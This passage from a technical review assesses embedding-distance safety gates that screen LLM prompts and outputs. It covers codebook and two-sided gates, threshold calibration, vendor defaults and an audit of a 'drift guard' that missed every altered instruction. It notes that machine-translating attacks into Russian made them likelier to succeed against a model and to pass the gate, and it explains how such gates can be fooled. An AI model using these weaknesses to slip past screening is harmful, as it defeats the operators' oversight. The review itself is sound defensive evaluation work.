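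Clumsy translation can also make an attack more likely both to succeed against the model and to pass the gate. On prompt-injection-safety, with no gate, 214 of the 500 attacks succeeded against Qwen3-4B when M2M100 translated them into Russian, compared with 60 when Google translated them and 14 in English. M2M100's translations were also more likely to pass the gate.

These counts may not be fully reliable. The rows for M2M100's Arabic are identical for Llama and GPT-3.5 on three of the four datasets, including the number of successful attacks. Two different models are unlikely to match this closely by chance, so it looks like a copying error.

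### Which kinds of harm separate well

In the second version of the HoloAegis paper (September 2026), Li and colleagues' two-sided gate reaches an AUC of 0.96 on toxic messages in ToxicChat and 0.987 on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests for testing language models. Its AUC is only 0.77 on BeaverTails, a large dataset of prompts and answers covering 14 kinds of harm.

Li and colleagues then sorted 13 of the 14 kinds of harm into four groups and measured each separately:

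| Group | What it contains | AUC, prompts | AUC, answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | Sexually explicit material, child abuse | 0.960 | 0.951 |
| Violence and harm | Mostly aiding or inciting violence; also self-harm, animal abuse and terrorism | 0.895 | 0.921 |
| Hate and harassment | Offensive language, discrimination | 0.885 | 0.890 |
| Illegal acts | Financial crime, drugs and weapons, privacy, misinformation, other unethical behaviour | 0.798 | 0.834 |

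Their explanation is that a group separates well when its texts resemble one another. A gate with clustered anchors should behave this way. The "illegal acts" group is scattered, since nearly half of its labels are for "non-violent unethical behaviour", a very broad category.

A gate needs harmful texts to be closer to one another than to harmless texts, so resemblance within a group can't fully explain which groups it catches. Requests for help breaking into someone's email account closely resemble one another, but they also resemble questions from people locked out of their own accounts. Sexual content has a distinctive vocabulary, so the texts resemble one another and differ from harmless ones. The results cover only four groups, too few to show whether similarity within a group or distinctive vocabulary matters more.

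The overall AUC of 0.77 is also lower than the AUC for any group. This would be very odd if all the tests had used the same scores and the same harmless texts, because the overall AUC would then be close to a weighted average of the group AUCs. It would differ only because Li and colleagues left a few prompts about controversial topics and politics out of all four groups. The group tests therefore probably used their own anchors or their own harmless texts. If so, each group's result describes a gate built for one kind of harm, and an operator who wants a single gate for all of them should expect an AUC closer to 0.77.

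The first version of the paper (August 2026) gave much higher numbers for several groups, including 0.949 for illegal acts and 0.942 for hate and harassment. The second version withdraws some of the first version's results, including a derivation meant to show that clustered anchors make the gate's boundary more stable than a full set of examples does. The derivation assumed that the full-set method averages over all the examples, but the method uses only the nearest few.

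Another table in the first version shows the false positive rate at 90% recall falling from 12.8% to 9.0% as the share of toxic messages rises from 1% to 20%. Adding toxic messages shouldn't change this rate except by chance.

### Detecting harm or detecting the dataset

The HarmBench result is the highest of these, but it is hard to interpret. HarmBench is a list of harmful behaviours, while calculating an AUC also requires harmless texts, and Li and colleagues don't say where theirs came from. If they came from a different source, the gate may have learned to tell the two sources apart rather than harmful from harmless text.

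Suppose the first coordinate of an embedding records whether a text is a terse command or a chatty question, and the second faintly records whether it is harmful. All the harmful examples come from a benchmark of terse commands, and all the harmless ones from a chat log. A two-sided gate with one anchor for each might have these anchors:

a_harm = (0.6, 0.1, 0.79)

a_safe = (−0.6, −0.1, 0.79)

The gate scores a text with embedding q = (x, y, z) as q · (a_safe − a_harm) = −1.2x − 0.2y and blocks it if the score is below zero.

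| New text | x, y | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, terse | 0.6, 0.1 | −0.74 | Blocked |
| Harmless, chatty | −0.6, −0.1 | +0.74 | Passed |
| Harmful, chatty | −0.6, 0.1 | +0.70 | Passed |
| Harmless, terse | 0.6, −0.1 | −0.70 | Blocked |

A test set made from the original two sources contains only the texts in the top two rows, and the gate's AUC on it is 1. On the texts in the bottom two rows, its AUC is 0. Testing on held-out examples doesn't reveal this problem, because those examples come from the same two sources.

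Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how large this effect can be. He collected 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets of attacks and ordinary text, and trained simple classifiers on activations, the vectors a language model computes internally. When training and test prompts came from the same datasets, the AUC was 0.996. When he tested on each dataset after leaving it out of training, the AUC fell to 0.912. HarmBench was among the worst cases. A classifier trained without it caught 42.8% of its 400 harmful prompts, and 65% when it read the activations at a slightly different point in the text. On AdvBench, another list of harmful requests, it caught at least 89% wherever it read the activations.

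A classifier could also name the dataset a prompt came from 89% of the time, and 97% of the time with a more detailed version of the activations. Many of the datasets were entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so recognizing one of these was enough to tell whether a prompt was harmful. But the problem also appeared on a dataset that was half harmful and half harmless, where accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% when Fomin left it out of training.

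His classifiers were not distance gates, but he also checked ordinary text embeddings. Prompts from the same dataset had an average similarity of 0.635, compared with 0.545 for prompts from different datasets. A distance gate uses this kind of similarity, so it could easily rely on the same shortcut.

None of this proves that HoloAegis does so on HarmBench, but another result also casts doubt on the test itself. Li and colleagues ran ShieldGemma, a safety classifier from Google, on the same 320 texts, and its AUC was 0.34. This means that when a harmful text was paired with a harmless one, ShieldGemma rated the harmless text as more harmful about two times out of three. Either the harmless texts are very unusual, or something went wrong with the labels or with the way the researchers scored ShieldGemma. The first version also reports an AUC of exactly 1 for detecting hallucinations in a set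 of 400 texts, which raises a similar doubt. The distance between embeddings doesn't measure whether a claim is true, so a perfect score suggests that the true and false texts differed in some other way.

ToxicChat is a better test in this respect because its toxic and harmless messages both come from real users of a chatbot, so the gate can't score 0.96 by distinguishing benchmark text from chat logs. The gate could still be relying heavily on vocabulary, and its anchors come from the same collection of messages, so the score may not carry over to a different chatbot.

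The codebook did best on Safe-guard, which was also the easiest to transfer to of the six datasets for which Fomin compared the two kinds of test. His classifiers labeled 97.9% of its prompts correctly after training on other Safe-guard prompts, and 96.7% without training on any. Its attacks are apparently easy to recognize, even for very different detectors. On JailbreakBench, where harmful and harmless requests also come from a single project, the codebook's AUC with BGE-M3 was about 0.7 at best.

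### Model outputs

Alanova and colleagues tested only prompts, and most of Li and colleagues' harm-detection tests also used only prompts. There is very little direct evidence on how well distance gates screen a model's answers. The comparison of BeaverTails prompts and answers in the table above may be the only published test of a distance gate on harmful answers.

In that comparison, the gate did slightly better on answers than on prompts, with mean AUCs of 0.899 and 0.885. The labels probably explain part of the difference. The BeaverTails annotators judged the answers, and Li and colleagues applied those labels to the prompts, so a prompt counts as harmful if its answer was harmful. If a model answered the same prompt once harmfully and once with a refusal, the prompt would have both labels, and no gate could get both right. The difference was largest for illegal acts, at 0.037, where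 an innocent-looking question can get a harmful answer. For sexual content, where the prompt usually makes the subject clear, the gate did slightly better on prompts.

Trained classifiers show the opposite pattern. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which describes a classifier for model outputs, reports that models of the same size classified answers less well than prompts on each of three benchmarks that label both. These benchmarks label the prompts themselves, so prompts aren't at the disadvantage they have in BeaverTails. A difference of 0.015 is not enough to conclude that distance gates work better on outputs.

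A distance gate will probably have trouble detecting harmful answers. A template attack has to include its template, but the answer doesn't repeat it, so a codebook of attack prompts would help little in checking answers. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) points out that an answer can be polite and free of profanity while giving detailed instructions for something illegal. Answers also tend to be longer than prompts. If two dangerous sentences sit in a thousand words of ordinary chemistry, a single embedding of the whole answer will mostly reflect the ordinary chemistry.

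HoloAegis's hallucination tests use model outputs, but they test for false claims, and a false claim about a historical date is not harmful in the sense that matters here. *Embedding-based Retrieval in Multimodal Content Moderation* (2025) describes a nearest-embedding system that TikTok uses alongside trained classifiers to respond quickly to new trends in harmful content. The method is similar, but it screens users' posts, which are copied from one another in a way that a model's answers to different questions are not.

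The missing tests would not be hard to run. *HaloGuard 2.0* compares trained classifiers on six existing sets of labelled answers, including sets from HarmBench, BeaverTails and Aegis 2.0. A researcher could test a distance gate on each set, with anchors made from answers in the other five, to measure how much of its performance it keeps when the source changes.

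## How is the threshold chosen, and how many harmless texts does it block?

Raising a deny gate's threshold makes it block fewer harmless texts and miss more harmful ones. An operator can choose the value with the best accuracy on labelled examples, fix the false positive rate first and accept the resulting recall, or keep the software's default. Almost all published measurements come from prompts rather than model outputs.

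### Best accuracy or a fixed false positive rate

Alanova and colleagues compared three rules for setting the codebook gate's threshold. One picks the threshold with the highest value of Youden's J:

J = true positive rate − false positive rate

If half the test texts are harmful, accuracy equals (1 + J)/2, so the threshold with the highest J is also the most accurate. Another rule maximizes F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of blocked texts that really are harmful. The third takes the highest recall available at a false positive rate of about 1%. These are the results for English prompts and the BGE-M3 encoder:

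| Dataset | Rule | Threshold | Harmful blocked | Harmless blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe-guard | Highest J | 0.649 | 95.3% | 2.6% |
| safe-guard | Highest F1 | 0.666 | 93.5% | 1.4% |
| safe-guard | 1% false positives | 0.679 | 91.9% | 1.0% |
| Aegis 2.0 | Highest J | 0.619 | 49.9% | 29.2% |
| Aegis 2.0 | Highest F1 | 0.473 | 98.9% | 95.8% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 1% false positives | 0.805 | 3.3% | 0.9% |

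On safe-guard, where most attacks follow templates, the rules give similar thresholds. On the mixed content of Aegis 2.0, the thresholds differ widely, and the one from the F1 rule blocks nearly every prompt. About 55% of the prompts in that test are harmful, so a gate that blocked everything would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 55% and an F1 of about 0.71. The best F1 at any threshold was 0.712, almost the same as blocking everything, so an F1 of 0.7 on a dataset like this is not evidence that a gate detects anything.

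Accuracy on a test set that is half harmful can also be misleading, because it counts blocking one harmless text as equal to missing one harmful text, while live traffic may contain a thousand harmless texts for every harmful one. Measuring accuracy on live traffic doesn't help, because at that ratio a gate that blocks nothing would be 99.9% accurate.

Setting the threshold for a fixed false positive rate avoids both problems, but that rate holds only for texts like the ones used to set it. Alanova and colleagues describe choosing the threshold on held-out prompts from prompt-injection-safety, which would give 0.79. Their recall of 91.9% on safe-guard evidently comes from a threshold of 0.679, fitted to safe-guard's own prompts, and at 0.79 the gate would catch fewer of the injections there. An operator who used 0.679 on prompts like those in prompt-injection-safety would block more than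 28% of the harmless ones.

A small validation set also leaves the false positive rate uncertain. If a gate blocks none of *n* harmless texts, its true false positive rate could be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). Supporting a claim that the rate is at most 1% therefore requires about 300 harmless texts, none of them blocked.

Even if a gate blocks 1% of harmless texts on average, as intended, it can block some kinds far more often. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *When Global Gating Is Enough*, tested a different kind of gate, which keeps documents out of a search index if they would turn up for too many unrelated queries. They set its threshold to flag 1% of ordinary documents. It flagged 1.1% of overview passages and no Wikipedia passages, but 86% of 1,000 legitimate documents that naturally turn up for many queries. That last figure was almost guaranteed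 to be high, because Pathak and Sharma had picked those documents with a measure very similar to the gate's. Still, a deny gate's errors will concentrate in the same way on the harmless texts nearest its anchors, such as a lecturer's questions about jailbreaks.

API7's *Calibrate Semantic Screening Guardrails* recommends first running a new gate in monitor mode, where it records scores without blocking texts. If harmful texts are rare, these logs are enough to set the false positive rate without labels. Suppose an operator logs 100,000 texts and puts the threshold at the 1,000th-highest score, so that the gate would block 1% of the traffic. If 100 of the texts are harmful and all of them score that high, the gate would block 900 of the 99,900 harmless texts, or about 0.9%. The logs can't show how many attacks the gate would miss, so measuring recall still requires labelled examples.

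Those logs need to include the texts that pass. Otherwise, as API7 points out, a gate with its threshold slightly too high looks just like one that isn't running.

### The values that vendors ship

Arize and WSO2 provide default thresholds. API7's gateway, AISIX, has no default and rejects a configuration that omits the threshold. OxideShield gives a threshold for its *semantic similarity guard* only in a worked example with a database of 33 attack embeddings.

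*Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (Russo, Bombini and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in use at an engineering company. The system answers questions by retrieving passages from technical specifications and giving them to a language model. Its allow gate uses the retrieved passages as anchors, so the anchors change with each question. The gate rejects a text if its average cosine with those passages is too low.

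| Gate | Texts screened | Documented setting | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arize, deny | Prompts or outputs | Cosine distance 0.2 (cosine 0.80) | Default |
| WSO2, deny and allow | Prompts | Cosine 0.65 | Default for both |
| API7, deny | Prompts | Cosine 0.47 | Example, "not a recommended value" |
| API7, allow | Prompts | Cosine 0.3 | Example |
| OxideShield, deny | Prompts | Cosine 0.85 | Worked example |
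| Russo and colleagues, allow | Questions | Mean cosine 0.3 | Chosen after testing |
| Russo and colleagues, allow | Answers | Mean cosine 0.5 | Chosen after testing |

A default threshold can be badly wrong for the encoder it is used with. WSO2's sample configuration uses OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. When API7 tested that encoder with its own deny lists, the median attack scored 0.448 and no harmless request scored above 0.498. At WSO2's default of 0.65, a deny gate with those lists would block no harmless requests but would miss well over half the attacks. An allow gate at 0.65 would refuse all the genuine customer-support questions API7 tested, which scored between 0.309 and 0.574 against its list of approved topics. WSO2's customers write their own phrases, so their scores will differ, but the same default is unlikely to suit both kinds of gate.

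Older versions of API7's AISIX had a similar problem. They defaulted to a threshold of 0.75, and upgraded systems keep that value for old policies. In API7's tests, the median English attack scored below 0.75 with each of the five encoders, so at least half of these attacks would have passed.

AISIX's sample output gate reuses the 0.47 threshold from its prompt gate. API7 says it did this only to make the example complete and never measured the threshold for outputs.

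The railway assistant's thresholds at least come from testing, though Russo and colleagues don't report how many questions or answers the thresholds wrongly reject. In the first round of testing, with 108 questions, testers complained that the refusal message appeared unnecessarily. This may be partly because the gate averages the cosines. If the assistant retrieves three passages with cosines of 0.6, 0.15 and 0.1 to the question, their mean is 0.28, so the gate refuses a question that the first passage might well answer. Testers noticed an improvement in the next version, which had a better retriever.

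The higher threshold for answers makes sense because the model writes its answers from the retrieved passages and reuses their vocabulary. It would also reuse that vocabulary in a wrong answer based on the same passages.

### Why a threshold does not carry over between encoders

In September 2026, API7 ran the same requests through five encoders. The harmful requests covered weapons, drugs, jailbreaks, personal data and mentions of competitors, and API7 used four deny examples for each subject. The English requests included 75 attacks and 40 harmless requests, and 25 of the harmless ones were on related subjects. For each encoder, API7 then found the lowest threshold that blocked no more than two of the 40 harmless requests. The last column combines its results for five types of attack.

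| Encoder | Highest score, unrelated harmless | Highest score, related harmless | Median attack | Threshold | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-embedding-3-large | 0.198 | 0.462 | 0.487 | 0.43 | 63% |
| text-embedding-3-small | 0.228 | 0.498 | 0.448 | 0.47 | 47% |
| qwen3-embedding-8b | 0.459 | 0.657 | 0.664 | 0.63 | 59% |
| bge-m3 | 0.480 | 0.629 | 0.600 | 0.61 | 49% |
| gemini-embedding-001 | 0.542 | 0.676 | 0.731 | 0.67 | 89% |

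In this test, an operator who kept a threshold of 0.55 but switched from text-embedding-3-large to gemini-embedding-001 would go from blocking no harmless requests to blocking 55% of them.

An encoder can give harmless requests high scores and still separate them well from attacks. The Gemini encoder gives harmless requests the highest scores in the table, but it scores attacks even higher and separates the two groups best. Only 12% of its attacks scored at or below the highest related harmless request, compared with 44% to 57% for the other four encoders. These percentages are rough because they come from a vendor's small test, and API7 measured recall on the same requests it used to set the thresholds. The encoders' score scales differ by far too much for these limitations to explain.

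In the codebook study, Alanova and colleagues tested two embedding models on the same English prompts from Aegis 2.0, with the same codebook. A threshold of about 0.80 blocked 0.9% of harmless prompts with BGE-M3 and 98.2% with multilingual-e5-large.

Part of the explanation is that many encoders crowd their embeddings into a narrow cone instead of spreading them over the whole sphere. Let *m* be the direction at the centre of the cone, and suppose two texts each have a cosine of *c* to it. If the texts have nothing else in common, the parts of their embeddings that don't point along *m* are at right angles to each other and contribute nothing to the dot product. Their cosine is then

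c × c = c²

So with *c* = 0.9, two unrelated texts would have a cosine of 0.81.

Pathak and Sharma averaged the embeddings of each topic's search queries and compared each result with the average for all topics. The mean cosine was 0.466 for MiniLM, 0.860 for bge-large and 0.961 for e5-large-v2. Squaring these gives rough estimates of 0.22, 0.74 and 0.92 for the cosine between two unrelated topics. Single texts would score lower, because they lie further from the centre than averages of many queries do, but the encoders clearly differ. OxideShield's threshold of 0.85 would be strict for MiniLM, the encoder in its example, and possibly useless for e5-large-v2.

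There may be a deeper problem. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied simple linear models of the kind that recommend films to users. Training fits the dot product between a user's vector and a film's vector, and some versions of the training leave each dimension's scale free. Suppose two films are at (1, 1) and (1, −1), and a user is at (1, 2). The user's dot products with the films are 3 and −1, and the cosine between the films is 0. Now double the films' first coordinate and halve their second, and do the reverse for the user:

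| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Films | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5) |
| User | (1, 2) | (0.5, 4) |
| Dot products with the user | 3 and −1 | 3 and −1 |
| Cosine between the films | 0 | 0.88 |

The model makes the same predictions, but two films that had nothing in common now look very similar. Steck and colleagues proved that the cosine can be arbitrary in such models. Another common way of training the same models determines the cosines uniquely. They suggest training on cosine directly as one remedy.

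They expect deep models to have similar problems but didn't test any. The exact argument doesn't apply to encoders that use one network for both texts, as *Sentence-BERT* does, because stretching a dimension for one text would also stretch it for the other and change the dot product. But a model trained on dot products can still store information in the lengths of its vectors, which cosine ignores. This may affect the railway assistant, which measures cosine with the encoder multi-qa-mpnet-base-dot-v1, whose name suggests training on dot products.

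Changing the language of the traffic can also shift the scores, even if the encoder stays the same. In API7's test of text-embedding-3-large with English deny examples, the median attack score was 0.487 in English but 0.378 in Chinese, below the threshold of 0.43. Chinese deny examples raised the Chinese median to 0.463. With bge-m3, the language made almost no difference.

### How adding anchors changes the false positive rate

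Since a single match is enough for a codebook gate to block a text, its false positive rate can climb quickly as the list grows. Suppose each entry has a probability *p* of reaching the threshold with a given harmless text, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of *N* entries does so is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If *p* is 1 in 10,000, a codebook of 3,453 entries blocks 29% of harmless texts, and one four times as large blocks 75%.

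Alanova and colleagues measured the effect by using a quarter, half, three quarters and all of their 13,811 entries. Each cell shows the share of harmful English prompts blocked, followed by the share of harmless ones:

| Codebook used | prompt-injection-safety | safe-guard | JailbreakBench | Aegis 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 94.8% / 63.2% | 82.4% / 0.7% | 62% / 28% | 16.9% / 5.5% |
| 50% | 96.4% / 71.0% | 89.1% / 1.2% | 68% / 41% | 21.6% / 8.2% |
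| 75% | 97.1% / 73.7% | 90.8% / 1.1% | 73% / 44% | 23.3% / 9.0% |
| 100% | 98.1% / 80.1% | 94.0% / 1.8% | 80% / 55% | 28.8% / 11.8% |

The false positive rate grew more slowly than the formula predicts. On prompt-injection-safety, 63.2% with a quarter of the codebook should have become 98% with all of it. Real entries aren't independent, because many are variants of the same attack, so a new entry often covers texts that an older one already blocks. (The small dip on safe-guard, from 1.2% to 1.1%, can't happen if the gate only gains entries and the threshold stays fixed. The smaller codebooks were probably separate random samples.)

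Whether the extra codebook entries were worth having depends on the dataset. On safe-guard, using the full codebook instead of a quarter of it raised the share of attacks caught by 11.6 percentage points and the false positive rate by 1.1 points. On JailbreakBench, it raised the share of harmful requests caught by 18 points and the share of harmless requests blocked by 27 points.

Alanova and colleagues don't state which threshold they used for these results. On safe-guard, the full codebook's results fall between those for thresholds of 0.649 and 0.666, which suggests they used about 0.66, the single value they propose for all languages. If they used it throughout, the bottom row shows that the same threshold, encoder and codebook can produce false positive rates from 1.8% to 80.1%, depending on the traffic.

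More anchors don't have to mean more false positives, though, if the operator adjusts the threshold as the list grows. Li and colleagues measured how many harmless ToxicChat messages a gate must block in order to catch 90% of the toxic ones, and then repeated the test with fewer toxic messages among the training examples:

| Toxic share of training examples | Harmless blocked, plain cosine threshold | Harmless blocked, HoloAegis |
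|---|---|---|
| 7.5% (the natural share) | 34.7% | 10.8% |
| 5% | 42.9% | 10.9% |
| 1% | 56.0% | 21.0% |

With fewer toxic examples, the gate had to accept looser matches to keep catching 90%, so it blocked more harmless messages. Adding examples therefore helps, but the threshold must be reset after each new batch. A gate that automatically adds attacks to its own list, as Rebuff can, will block more and more harmless texts if nobody adjusts the threshold.

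At the natural share, HoloAegis's two-sided score wrongly blocked less than a third as many harmless messages as the plain threshold did.

### Harmless questions with alarming words

ToxicChat consists of everyday messages, most of which look nothing like toxic ones. XSTest is harder. Its 450 questions are designed to expose systems that refuse too much, and they pair harmless questions containing alarming words with harmful questions. For instance, a question about how to kill a frozen computer program might be paired with one about killing a person.

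Li and colleagues measured an AUC of only 0.625 for HoloAegis on XSTest (95% confidence interval 0.546 to 0.704). A trained language-model guard scored 0.98 on the same questions, so it is possible to tell the harmful ones from the harmless ones. Li and colleagues conclude that distances between embeddings cannot capture distinctions of this kind.

The gate did better with fewer anchors, reaching 0.731 with 30 per side instead of 300. XSTest is too small to supply 300 anchors per side, so at that setting each training question presumably becomes its own anchor. If a harmless test question's harmful counterpart is among those anchors, it may be the closest match and push the score toward harmful. Averaging several questions into one anchor would weaken this effect. With so few questions, part of the improvement could also be due to chance.

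An AUC of 0.625 doesn't predict how well the gate would work on a typical chatbot's traffic, where fewer harmless texts resemble harmful ones. The gate's AUC may be closer to 0.625 at a pharmacy or a computer-security help desk, where customers ask about poisons and break-ins for ordinary reasons.

### How many blocked texts are actually harmful?

As API7's *AISIX 1.0.0* (2026) points out, a similarity score is not the probability that a request is malicious. That probability also depends on how common malicious requests are. If a share π of all texts is harmful, R is the gate's recall and F its false positive rate, then the share of blocked texts that are harmful is

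precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Suppose a service receives 100,000 texts, of which 100 are harmful. A gate with 90% recall and a false positive rate of 34.7% blocks 90 harmful texts and 0.347 × 99,900, or about 34,665, harmless ones. The same calculation for other published results gives:

| Gate and test prompts | Recall | False positive rate | Harmful blocked | Harmless blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
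| Plain cosine threshold, ToxicChat | 90% | 34.7% | 90 | 34,665 | 0.3% |
| Arize, jailbreaks and role-play | 86.4% | 13.95% | 86 | 13,936 | 0.6% |
| HoloAegis, ToxicChat | 90% | 10.8% | 90 | 10,789 | 0.8% |
| Codebook, safe-guard in English | 91.9% | 1.0% | 92 | 999 | 8.4% |
| Codebook, Aegis 2.0 in English | 3.3% | 0.9% | 3 | 899 | 0.4% |

Even the best of these gates, the codebook on safe-guard with a threshold fitted to the test data, blocks about 11 harmless texts for every harmful one. Choosing the threshold with the highest J instead would catch about 3 more harmful texts but block about 1,600 more harmless ones.

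Precision depends heavily on the assumed share of harmful texts. At 7.5%, the natural share of toxic messages in Li and colleagues' training data, precision would be about 40% for HoloAegis and about 17% for the plain threshold. A gate can therefore have acceptable precision on a benchmark with many harmful texts, while nearly all the texts it blocks are harmless in a service where harmful ones are rare.

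If 1 text in 1,000 is harmful, a gate with 90% recall would need a false positive rate of about 0.09% for half of its blocks to be correct. To verify that rate, an operator would need to run more than 3,000 harmless texts through the gate with no wrong blocks.

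## Why can a text and its opposite get almost the same score?

Frias, whose proof about hyperbolic distance came up earlier, tested two versions of an instruction to clinical trial staff. One tells them to withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness, and the other replaces "withhold" with "administer". When Frias ran both through a gate from a working agent system, their cosine similarity was 0.9608.

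Reversing an instruction usually means changing a word or two, while fully paraphrasing it means changing most of the words. An encoder that responds mainly to wording therefore places the reversal closer to the original than it places the paraphrase. Frias measured the difference with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of distinct words that two texts share by the number that appear in either. If "withhold … from" becomes "administer … to" and the rest stays the same, the two sentences share 9 of 13 words, for an index of 0.69. The paraphrase "Do not give the trial medication to anyone with a tight chest" shares only "the" and "chest" with the original, 2 words of 21, for an index of 0.10. In Frias's data, reversals averaged about 0.72 and full paraphrases about 0.06.

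Frias argues that this comes from language itself, not one author's habits, because people form a negative sentence by adding to an affirmative one.

### A gate that approved everything

The audited gate, a "drift guard", checks whether a rewritten instruction still means the same as the original, so it works as an allow gate with the original as its only anchor. It flags the rewrite if the cosine similarity between the two texts is below 0.60. It screens instructions inside agent software, so the results don't cover users' prompts or a chatbot's answers.

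Frias tested the guard on 56 rewrites that changed the meaning and 15 that kept it. The guard flagged none of them. The rewrites that changed the meaning scored between 0.832 and 0.9997, and the faithful ones between 0.869 and 0.993, all far above the threshold.

Raising the threshold would hardly have helped. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026), a paper on software that reuses stored answers for similar questions, explains that if an invalid text scores at least as high as a valid one, every threshold that admits the valid text also admits the invalid one. To pass all 15 faithful rewrites, the guard would need a threshold no higher than 0.869, which would also let through every changed rewrite that scored above that.

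Frias reports balanced accuracy, the average of the share of changed texts flagged and the share of faithful texts passed. A gate that approves everything scores 0.5. Even when Frias chose the threshold using the test answers, the guard reached only 0.573 on one test set and 0.550 on the other.

The guard did worst on weakened obligations and changed quantities. The AUCs in this table show how well distance from the original separated changed rewrites from faithful ones:

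| Kind of change | AUC, first test set | AUC, separately written set |
|---|---|---|
| Weakened obligation ("must" to "should") | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| Changed quantity or unit | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| Deleted constraint | 0.480 | 0.467 |

An AUC of zero means that every weakened instruction scored as more faithful than every faithful one. The size of the edit probably explains part of this. Changing "must" to "should" replaces one word, while deleting a constraint can remove a whole phrase. The faithful rewrites in the first set also changed more words than the unfaithful ones, with an average Jaccard index of 0.33 against about 0.65. The AUCs therefore don't show whether the encoder fails to register changes in obligation or just responds more strongly to larger edits. Each AUC is also based on few rewrites, because the two sets contain only 26 and 30 changed texts,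 spread over several kinds of change.

### Why a natural test set gives the wrong answer

Lexical overlap is a confounder here, meaning a second difference between the two groups that could produce the result by itself. Suppose an encoder gives each variant of a text a cosine of 0.6 + 0.4 × overlap, and takes off 0.05 if the variant has the opposite meaning. With Frias's average overlaps, the four possible combinations score as follows:

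| Variant | Overlap with the original | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning, close wording | 0.72 | 0.888 |
| Opposite meaning, close wording | 0.72 | 0.838 |
| Same meaning, distant wording | 0.06 | 0.624 |
| Opposite meaning, distant wording | 0.06 | 0.574 |

At equal overlap, this encoder always scores the variant with the same meaning higher than the reversal, so it does detect the change of meaning. But people naturally write test cases in which reversals stay close to the original wording and restatements move away from it, as in the two middle rows. The reversal then scores 0.838 and the restatement 0.624. If every pair follows this pattern, the AUC is exactly 0, and the encoder appears to treat opposite meanings as more similar than equivalent ones.

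Frias built a test set with all four combinations for each original text. Its two tasks are deciding whether two hypotheses are distinct and deciding whether a constraint survives a rewrite. Each task has 10 originals with four variants each, for a total of 80 pairs. Frias matched the overlaps without using any encoder, so encoder scores could not influence the choice of texts.

He then scored the pairs with nine encoder configurations, some of which used the same encoder with different settings. When he compared only the opposites with similar wording and the agreements with different wording, as a natural test set would, the AUC was exactly 0 in 13 of the 18 combinations of configuration and task, and at most 0.040 in the other five. When he used all the pairs and compared only texts with similar overlap, the AUCs ranged from 0.440 to 0.815, with a median of about 0.73 on each task.

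The deployed guard uses the encoder nomic-embed-text-v1.5 with embeddings shortened to 256 entries. This configuration was among the worst, scoring 0.535 and 0.440, which is about chance. Full-length embeddings scored 0.490 and 0.550, so the shortening did not cause the poor results.

The strongest encoders did much better. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases with the same overlap, about 0.72, the encoders bge and mxbai reached AUCs of 0.900 and 0.895 on the hypothesis task, and 0.790 and 0.820 on the constraint task. These figures are rough because there were only ten pairs of each kind. The 95% confidence interval for the highest AUC runs from 0.73 to 1.00, and only 8 of the 18 comparisons of this type were clearly better than chance.

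All nine configurations were far better at telling close wording from distant wording, with AUCs of at least 0.975. That test was easy because Frias had deliberately made the difference in wording large. With smaller differences, the AUCs fell to between 0.62 and 0.93.

The confounder also led Frias to claim earlier in his study that reversals move an embedding 2.6 to 10.3 times less than restatements do, which held in all 180 comparisons. Once the overlap was equal, reversals moved the embedding *more* in 29 of 36 comparisons, and he withdrew the claim.

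### Why a better encoder isn't enough

In the made-up example above, the encoder separates the two meanings perfectly at each level of overlap, but a gate with a single threshold makes mistakes. A threshold of 0.86 rejects both reversals but also the faithful restatement. A threshold of 0.60 approves both faithful texts but also the close-worded reversal. Either way the balanced accuracy is 0.75, and no other threshold does better. The ideal threshold would be about 0.863 for close wording and 0.599 for distant wording, but the gate uses only the cosine, which doesn't show which threshold applies.

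Real encoders have the same problem. Frias found that the best threshold shifted by 0.11 to 0.56 between close and distant wording, with a median shift of 0.264. He also tested five fixed thresholds from software or vendors' advice, ranging from 0.30 to 0.95, with every configuration on both tasks. Balanced accuracy was never above 0.700, and the median was 0.525.

Two of those thresholds are defaults in popular toolkits for building applications on language models. A LlamaIndex component accepts an answer if its cosine similarity to a reference answer is at least 0.8. On Frias's pairs, it accepted 42.5% to 85% of the wrong answers, depending on the encoder. A LangChain filter that removes documents as redundant at 0.95 dropped the disagreeing document in 20% to 90% of cases. Frias also read the test suites of four such components and found no test that used two texts with similar wording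 but different decisions, which may be why the developers hadn't noticed the problem.

Frias then tested three repairs on the drift guard's two sets of rewrites:

| Repair | First test set | Separately written set |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to mxbai and keep a single threshold | 0.485 | 0.433 |
| Decide from the cosine and the word overlap together | 0.750 | 0.533 |
| Replace the cosine with an inference model | 0.831 | 0.533 |

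The last row shows AUCs and the others appear to be balanced accuracies, so 0.5 is chance in every row. An inference model takes two texts together as input and predicts whether one follows from the other or contradicts it.

Frias had predicted that the gate using word overlap would work. He fitted it on the balanced pairs and left it unchanged for both tests. It probably failed on the second set because the faithful rewrites there varied much more in their overlap with the originals, from 0.06 to 0.79, compared with 0.11 to 0.50 in the first set. A rule that treats high overlap as a sign of a reversal will reject a faithful rewrite that changes only a few words. An operator who tested the gate only on the first set would have had good reason to deploy it.

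The second set contains only ten faithful rewrites, so these failures are not conclusive. The confidence interval for the inference model runs from 0.36 to 0.71, so the model could still be a moderately useful repair.

The audit has other limits, most of which Frias states himself. One annotator labelled all the pairs, and one language model generated all the texts, in the style of short software or clinical instructions. Even the "separately written" set came from an isolated session, not an independent person. Frias audited only one deployed system from end to end. The exact AUCs could easily change with new texts. The guard's failure to flag any of the 56 changes is harder to attribute to chance, because even the lowest-scoring change was 0.23 above the threshold.

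### Earlier findings on negation

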